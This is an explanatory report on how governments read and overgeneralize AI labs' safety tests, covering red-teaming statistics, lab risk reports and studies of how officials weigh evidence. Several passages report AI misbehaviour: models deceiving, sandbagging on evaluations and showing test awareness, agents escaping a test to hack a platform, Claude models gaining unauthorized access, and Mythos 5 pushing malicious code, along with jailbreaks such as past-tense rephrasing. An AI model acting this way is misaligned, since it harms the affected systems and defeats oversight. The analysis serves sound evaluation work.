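# How policymakers interpret and overgeneralize AI labs' safety demonstrations

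## What AI labs report about safety and how it reaches government

In November 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter urging the US director of national intelligence to organize a national defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks. One of its four examples was a single security test in which, according to researchers at the AI company Cohere, a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. The letter acknowledged that the finding did not establish deliberate malice, but presented it as a concern about foreign-developed AI models in general.

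The companies that build the most capable AI models, known in the field as labs or frontier developers, test their own products and pass some of the results to governments. A safety demonstration is a test, experiment or live showing offered as evidence that a model or a safeguard is safe or unsafe. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a trained refusal or an automatic filter. Ministers, legislators and regulators now often have to decide what a demonstration shows about the model, its maker or AI as a whole.

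Showing that an AI model is safe is hard because these models are general-purpose. The same model drafts letters, repairs software and answers questions about viruses, and no set of tests covers everything people will ask of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the science with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. It notes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Older safety-critical industries often have to meet reliability thresholds of that kind.

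### The evidence labs produce

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. In more elaborate evaluations, testers give the model a computer and some tools and see whether it can, for example, break into a practice network. Testers want to know what a determined misuser could get out of the model, so they try to bring out its full ability, which is called elicitation, and often turn its safeguards off. Developers frequently give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A high score under those conditions doesn't show how much of the model's ability an ordinary customer could reach.

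Red-teaming tests how well a model's safeguards hold up. Testers leave the safeguards on and search for a jailbreak, a way of using the model that gets past them. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class, such as most kinds of help with hacking. According to the AI company Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private organizations spent thousands of hours red-teaming its model Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. Red-teaming results depend on who attacked the safeguards and for how long.

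Other experiments test what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Researchers invent a situation, such as a company that gives the model a goal and an opportunity to cheat, and record what the model does. Bengio and colleagues review work in which researchers trained models to give false information to complete a task, and the models kept doing so after later safety measures. Other researchers found that models did worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues add that models may not behave the same way in real use as in such experiments. Experimenters often choose scenarios that make bad behaviour easy to see.

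An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. One group attempts the task with the model, another attempts it with the tools they already had, such as a search engine, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. This is closer than a benchmark to what a security official wants to know, though volunteers have to stand in for attackers and harmless tasks for dangerous ones. Sometimes the tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their pre-release testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. An official can easily retell this as a finding that the models do provide such help.

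Labs report these results in several kinds of documents. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. In a company risk report, the lab also argues what overall level of risk the results imply. A safety case, the most formal of the three, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. These documents build on the companies' safety frameworks, which set out in advance what a lab will do if a model crosses a capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and where they set the thresholds, so the same test result can trigger new precautions at one lab and none at another.

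Access to all this is uneven. The table gives the usual arrangement, from which individual releases depart.

| Evidence | Who designs it | Who sees the full data | What the lab publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Lab staff, sometimes with contractors; government institutes design their own | The lab; an institute sees its own runs | Scores and short descriptions of the tests |
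| Red-teaming of safeguards | The lab and the outside testers it invites | The lab; each outside team knows its own attacks | Effort spent and the most serious type of jailbreak found, seldom the working attack |
| Staged experiment on behaviour | Lab researchers or outside research groups | Whoever ran the experiment | A paper or part of a system card, with selected transcripts |
| Uplift study | The lab, often with a specialist contractor | The lab and the contractor | The difference between groups, without hazardous details |
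| System card | The lab | The lab | The whole document, with contents of the lab's choosing |
| Company risk report | The lab | The lab, and any reviewer it admits | A public version, sometimes with passages removed |

### Why governments depend on the labs

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety testing. In the US, federal researchers run cars into walls with dummies inside, analyse the data, share it with the public and set national standards. AI developers do most of the testing of their own models and keep most of the data.

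Bengio and colleagues describe an information asymmetry between AI labs and outsiders. A lab knows what data it trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations, but outsiders often know none of this. The lab also holds the logs of how people use the model. Anthropic, for instance, requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks, and governments have no equivalent record unless the company shares one. Labs have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of the model. But secrecy can also hide bad practice, and outsiders cannot tell from the secrecy alone which reason applies.

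A ministry cannot check a result by building its own copy of the model, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if costs keep growing by a factor of about 3.5 each year, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Labs also use internal models that are more capable than any they sell, and the lab's own account of those models may be the only one available.

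Governments have set up testing institutes to narrow the gap. Britain's was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of government and not an independent regulator. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute tests models before and after release, does its own research, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. They write that its main weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. The institute has not asked for such a power, and it writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

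CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the British institute's American counterpart and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, and is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Its agreements with developers also allow for testing in classified settings. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said its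 staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could mute its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Even the terms of testing may not be public. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Other developments have partly closed the information gap. Capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, give outside researchers more to study, and several jurisdictions now have rules on transparency and incident reporting, though Bengio and colleagues consider these rules too recent to judge their usefulness.

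### Who reads the evidence

Ministers and their staff get information about AI safety mainly through briefings and letters from the labs and from government testing institutes. Legislators get it through hearings, written evidence and correspondence with ministers. Regulators receive the documents and incident reports that a law or code of practice requires developers to file. Security agencies take part in classified tests, and in the United States their experts also work with CAISI through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The testing institutes have the most direct access, since voluntary agreements let them examine the models themselves. All of these groups also read system cards and the news.

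A finding can pass along several of these routes in a day or two. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day. Also on 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to his office's official summary, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). By evening, the international press was reporting the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

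Legislators are further removed from the test data. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British lower house, then asked the AI minister in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what confidence the government had that developers were testing models robustly enough before release. Onwurah was three steps from the data, because the letter asked a minister about the government's trust in tests that companies run on their own models.

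### Four ways to overgeneralize

Overgeneralizing means drawing a broader conclusion than the evidence supports. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests establishing what someone is claiming and what they tested, then comparing the two. In AI policy, the mismatch between them takes four common forms.

One overgeneralization is to treat a result on one test as evidence about all uses. Stanford HAI distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion, and it supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not that the model is intelligent. Safety, like intelligence, is a construct. A lab can measure how often a model refuses a list of harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing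 such requests in the past tense bypassed a model's safety training. They also describe models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models had benchmark scores similar to the originals' but made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often.

The Senate letter extends a finding about one model to "foreign-developed" models in general. Cohere's researchers reported on a Qwen model, and the connection could have come from something specific to that version or to the software around it. "Foreign-developed" is a very broad category, which for US policymakers includes the models of Cohere itself, a Canadian company. Generalizing across models can be reasonable, since Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses, but someone has to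 test the other models to find out whether they do.

Officials also go wrong when they assume an old finding still holds. Through most of 2025, the AI Security Institute measured open-weight models as 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. When it tested more recent models, the lag was 4 to 7 months. An official who still plans around the older figure has two or three months less to prepare than the plan assumes. Broader judgements also become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, drawing on work published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face incident does not obviously meet their definition, but an official who repeats their claim about "current systems" at the end of 2026 is describing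 the models of 2025.

The last form of overgeneralization is treating the failure to find a flaw as proof that none exists. After many hours of red-teaming, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In the same statement, the company wrote that someone would probably find one eventually. A briefing note that includes only the first point wrongly implies that the model is guaranteed to have no universal jailbreak.

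Any of the four can produce false reassurance or false alarm. Officials can reject a useful model over one poor score as easily as they can accept a dangerous one over one good score. Both errors do harm, and officials can seldom wait for complete evidence, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. False alarms probably come to light faster, however. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government forced Fable 5 offline three days after its launch over a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic had the data and a strong reason to object, and it did so the same day. A lab has much less reason to correct officials quickly when they overestimate its model's safety. That correction is then left to a testing institute, if it has seen the model and is still publishing.

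## What a single safety demonstration can and cannot establish

A failed safety test can prove that a model is able to do something harmful, but a passed test cannot prove that it never will. If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for a nerve agent, that one transcript proves that the model can do it. If the model refuses a thousand such requests, the refusals do not prove that it will refuse the next one, because the tester has tried only some of the requests people will ever make.

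A transcript of a model giving dangerous instructions demonstrates a safety failure only for the version tested, with that day's safeguard settings, and only if the instructions would work. It also doesn't show how often the model fails. The transcript can be the same whether the tester succeeded on the first attempt or once in 10,000 attempts, so a minister who sees it has to ask how many attempts there were.

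### How much a clean test rules out

A long run of passes still gives some evidence that failures are rare, and medical statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how much. If none of n independent trials ends in failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster in a new operation.

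The rule estimates the highest failure rate at which a model would still have a 5% chance of passing every trial. If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n, which we set equal to 5% to solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose a lab sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If customers then make 10 million requests of the same kind, the test result is compatible with up to 100,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million requests, the lab would need 30 million trials without a failure, three times the number of customer requests.

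Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the surgeons had reported a blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how many patients the surgeons had treated. Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety specialists.

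Officials can also make the opposite mistake and treat a high bound as evidence that a model is dangerous. A small test gives a high bound even if the model is safe, so a model with 300 clean trials isn't necessarily ten times as risky as one with 3,000. A ministry should not budget for 100,000 failures just because a lab ran a short test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire when used in further calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead.

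A clean run, in which a model passes every prompt, is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public test suites. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a clean run puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one failure in 174 requests, with 95% confidence. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, so AdvBench is good at catching such models. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass them all 59% of the time. Catching that model with 95% reliability takes about 3,000 prompts, and catching one that fails once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000. The largest suite Kaur examined had 2,100. Kaur argues that for catastrophic harms that rare, labs should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger prompt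 sets.

The same arithmetic shows that a failure doesn't always outweigh a run of passes. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. Over 520 prompts, a 1% rate should produce about five failures and a 0.5% rate two or three, so a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. But if the official wants to know whether the model can fail at all, one failure is enough to show that it can.

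### Why the bound fails against attackers

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the rest. In one of Kaur's examples, the prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, which reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts. The lab's 300 prompts would then count as roughly 88, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 3.4%.

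Resemblance to real use is a harder problem. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as they were to the real queries. The difference matters less than it might, because the real queries came from ordinary users and the suites imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the suites with. Without a reason to think a test resembles real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on failures in use.

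Attackers widen the gap because they don't choose requests at random. They drop approaches that fail, refine those that nearly work and share those that succeed. Once someone finds a reliable jailbreak, the failure rate for everyone who uses it is close to 100%, whatever it was in the lab's test. The figure of 100,000 failures in 10 million requests is therefore an upper limit only if users' requests resemble the test prompts.

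Red-teamers can search for failures as attackers do, but a hundred probes from one expert, each adapted to the last reply, count as a single trial. Kaur suggests comparing how often the team would break an unsafe model with how often it would break an acceptable one. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a new model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If another team breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, even five separate failures to break the model lower those odds by less than a factor of nine.

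To estimate these rates, a lab can have its red team test a model that it knows to be weak. Kaur finds that labs routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the testers succeed against them. This makes the thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5 hard to interpret, because an official would need to know how often that much effort finds a flaw when there is one.

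### Other limits on a result

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers may leave out a tool the model needs, let it give up early, or mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. A determined user would fix all of these. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) critiques the major labs' reports and collects examples. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests could not support that conclusion.

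Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind first reported that a model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Real users can try again, and a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Stein-Perlman calls the examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

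Test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is harder to fix. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in a set of tests and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. The scores are the same in either case, so they can't establish whether the newer models are safer or may only look safer.

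A model's belief that it is being tested can also make bad results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. The break-ins alone don't establish whether Claude would have attacked systems it knew were real.

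The same cases show that a count of failures depends on how thoroughly someone looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The same checks apply to AI tests.

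Results also go out of date when developers retrain a model, connect it to new tools or adjust its filters. Sometimes a safeguard does not work as testers assumed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then retroactively raised its rating for one type of chemical and biological risk, though to no higher than "low". An official who used the earlier rating would have been relying on a safeguard that was partly missing.

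Many demonstrations also don't compare the model with the tools people already have. A transcript in which a model correctly explains a dangerous laboratory procedure is alarming, but the model may add little if the same explanation is in a textbook. Uplift studies make this comparison, although a finding of no uplift is easy to misread too. Reassuring results need a baseline just as much. A score of 40% on a virology test could be far below an expert's score or well above it.

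### From the measurement to the claim

Even a well-run test can mislead if the conclusion is about something the test didn't measure. Stanford HAI's three questions, about the claim, the test and whether the two match, help to catch this. The guide applies them to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly, and some developers have presented high scores as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning.

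The modest version of the claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The test fits this claim well because experts wrote the questions and models that score high on it also do well on other graduate-level assessments.

A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized scientific fields. GPQA covers three sciences and is entirely multiple choice, so Stanford HAI wants more evidence, such as questions in medicine and engineering and some that require a written answer. GPQA results give little support to the broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning ability. Supporting that claim would require tests of many kinds of reasoning, comparisons with other established benchmarks and good results outside science, for instance on logic puzzles or philosophical arguments.

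The score is the same in all three cases. Stanford HAI argues that a test is valid or invalid only in relation to a particular claim, so an official who asks whether GPQA is a good benchmark also needs to ask what claim it is being used to support. Stanford HAI describes its ratings of GPQA as subjective, and other experts might rate it differently. But to answer the questions, the person making the claim has to write it down, which is often enough to expose the gap between the score and the claim.

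The brief concentrates on capabilities, though it presents its method as suitable for claims about risk too. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples of such claims, including "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench". To conclude from that figure that the model is safe enough to release, a lab has to explain why the remaining 6% is tolerable. Another example is the claim that an outside red team found no uplift above the lab's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To know what the team tested, a reader needs its protocol and the reasoning behind the threshold. Labs almost never publish either, so outsiders can't judge whether the test matches the claim.

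### The 2025 critique of company reports

In a critique published in June 2025, Stein-Perlman examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic presented their tests for dangerous capabilities, mainly help with biological weapons and hacking. The main complaint was that the companies listed results, many of them high, and concluded that the model was below the danger threshold without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

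OpenAI's report on its model o3 is the clearest case. The company wrote that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological weapons, which implied that they were not there yet. The report gave results from four biology tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered it nearly saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress, and it matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores left o3 below the threshold, or what score would have put it above.

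Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area and reported six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous but that the smaller Sonnet 4 was not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. For an earlier model, Anthropic had declared one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but it did not mention this when it reported on the Claude 4 models.

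DeepMind's scores on hacking tests were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, even though the company gave no threshold. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, yet OpenAI judged that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at them and did not define "sufficiently." Meta and Amazon disclosed less, saying they had done some testing but publishing no results.

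Stein-Perlman argued that the reports could not rule out danger, and the evidence quoted makes that hard to dispute. It does not prove that the models were dangerous, and Stein-Perlman did not claim that it did. Most replies to the article addressed other points. One reader supported the complaint about elicitation, writing that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security holes and that testers who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. Another defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests at the time did not require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it went, so a model could do very well on them and still be little use to an attacker. Anthropic could have made this argument in its own report. It is a serious reason to discount high scores, but it also implies that the tests provided little evidence of either danger or safety.

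Stein-Perlman suggested in a comment that test results probably had little influence on companies' decisions and perhaps helped governments, "but I don't really see it."

The companies' claims soon changed. Stein-Perlman's August 2025 follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and argued instead that safeguards kept the models safe. The evidence for safety therefore had to come from red-teaming and from security against model theft, rather than from capability tests. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their filters. DeepMind had published almost none, and xAI's claims were doubtful because its model answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin.

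### Whether reports have improved in 2026

Reports have become more explicit about their reasoning, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) set out the company's case that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic released it with a review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The August 2026 *Risk Report* divides the case on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, into eight numbered claims. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the claim that fails, which is much of what Stein-Perlman had asked for. The company also included unflattering facts, such as a case, highlighted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), of AI agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

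A better-organized argument can still rest on weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. An official who heard only that an independent reviewer had endorsed the conclusion would not know that Anthropic's evidence had failed to persuade the reviewer.

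The same split appeared after the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive internal data, but the public version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, so the public has a more trustworthy verdict than before but can check little of the evidence for it.

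There is little sign across the industry that outsiders can check more than before. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between its last two editions. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that in the 2025 edition no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, outsiders cannot rule out that a high score reflects memorized answers. Kaur searched nine public documents from frontier developers for exact counts and found only one result that gave both the number of failures and the number of trials. Readers need the number of trials to apply the rule of three.

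Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, judged some companies more favorably. They scored model documents against a list of 23 kinds of disclosure, with extra weight for safety. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI met about 80% of the requirements, while most other providers fell below 60%. The documents were also hard to compare because information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. Companies earn points for covering a subject, so a report can score well without showing that its results support its conclusions.

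The table sets common results beside the most that each can support when the test was sound.

| Result | Strongest conclusion it supports | Usual overreach |
|---|---|---|
| One working jailbreak or harmful answer | This version can fail in this way, under these conditions | The model fails often, or all models do |
| No failures in 300 independent trials | The failure rate is probably below 1% in use that resembles the test | The model does not fail |
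| A red team finds no universal jailbreak | Testers with this skill, access and time did not find one | There is no universal jailbreak |
| A model refuses 94% of a set of harmful prompts | It refused that share of those prompts | It blocks 94% of real attacks |
| A low score on a test of dangerous skills | The model did poorly with the tools and attempts it had | The model lacks the skills |
| A high score on a science benchmark | The model answers questions of that kind well | It reasons like a scientist, or can guide a novice through building a weapon |
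| Accurate hazardous information, with no comparison group | People can get this information from the model | The model makes an attack easier than existing tools do |
| Good behaviour in a staged experiment | The model behaved well in that scenario, perhaps because it suspected a test | It will behave well in use |
| Bad behaviour in a staged experiment | The model can behave this way in conditions like those | It behaves this way in ordinary use |
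| An outside reviewer agrees that risk is low | The reviewer reached that view about those models with the evidence it had | The company's report proves that risk is low, including for later models |

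## How officials weigh evidence in experiments

Researchers have studied how much officials let evidence change their minds by giving them the results of real or invented studies and recording what they conclude. Nearly all of these experiments concern foreign aid, education or local services, but they test skills that officials also need when reading AI safety results, such as noticing how uncertain a result is.

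### How far one result changes an official's mind

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment from a starting level of 90%. They spread their bets over a range of possible effects, which showed what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw two invented study results and estimated again. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than a participant had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals (which indicate a precise study), wide ones or none.

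A simple formula describes how people revise an estimate after seeing a study: new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate). Someone with a k of 0 ignores the study, and someone with a k of 1 adopts its result. Under Bayes' rule, the usual standard for rational updating, k equals the variance of the old belief divided by that variance plus the variance of the study result. So k should be high when the person was unsure and the study is precise, and it should not depend on whether the news is good.

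Participants in Vivalt and Coville's experiment moved further towards a result when it was good news. With the most erratic answers left out, k, the share of the distance they moved from their earlier estimate towards the result, was 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. An official who would move halfway towards a disappointing result would therefore move about two-thirds of the way towards an encouraging one. The finding is somewhat fragile, because the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule for excluding answers. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but this was significant in only one of three analyses.

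Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of the two biases on a typical participant who reads six studies. That person would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. The person would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The overconfidence is the more serious error here because the estimate is only slightly too high.

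Policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than researchers did and were more confident in them, even though they knew less about the programmes. But after both groups saw the results, their biases did not differ significantly. Participants also took uncertainty into account. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the organizers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash payments.

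Brazilian mayors also responded to research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own town. The officials could then bid for the results of a real study, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. Almost all of them bid, and the average bid was 45 tickets out of 100. When they learned a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it.

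Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the Brazilian officials they studied favoured good news, or news that confirmed what they already thought. The good-news bias may depend on the setting, or it may be smaller than Vivalt and Coville estimated. The two teams agree more closely on precision. The Brazilian officials gave more weight to larger studies, but much less than a Bayesian would have. One study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. By the researchers' rough calculation, a Bayesian would have given it about 11 times the weight, relative to prior beliefs, and the officials gave it 1.8 times. The two studies differ in size about as much as a safety test with 300 prompts and one with 3,000.

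Hjort and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 1,818 mayors at a national convention. They invited about half to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 38% of those invited came. The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% of municipalities had sent reminders, and attending the session raised the chance of sending them by about 10 percentage points. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that a bare recommendation would have worked as well, so the mayors may have acted on the research without evaluating it.

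Officials can accept a disappointing result and still draw an unhelpful lesson from it. Briscese and List showed US policymakers a large field experiment in which a popular incentive to open college savings accounts had no effect. The policymakers had been too optimistic about the incentive and lowered their estimates of its effect, but afterwards they also wanted less experimentation.

### What officials look for in a study

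*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports a companion experiment in which 172 policy professionals chose repeatedly between two programmes. Each programme came with a study, and the researchers varied its method, location, result and precision, and whether a local expert recommended the programme. Government policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if the expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the study came from their own country instead of another region. A later version of the paper revised these figures to 5.0 and 5.8.

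These are large sacrifices, because the median cash-payment programme raises enrolment by only about 5 points. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the choices were hypothetical. Aid-agency staff strongly preferred precise results and randomized experiments, but neither preference was statistically significant among policymakers. Preferring local evidence is often sensible, since a programme that works in one country may fail in another. Trust in a local expert is harder to assess, because participants knew nothing about how the expert reached the recommendation.

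*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), the newest experiment of this kind, tested more features on many more people than earlier ones. It surveyed 1,713 US local government employees in November 2025. Only 2.5% were elected, and most were managers or frontline staff. Respondents compared pairs of invented programmes on housing, crime or staff wellbeing, described in tables with up to 15 kinds of information. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Replacing a focus group with a randomized experiment added 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Favourable rather than unfavourable local politics added 8.9.

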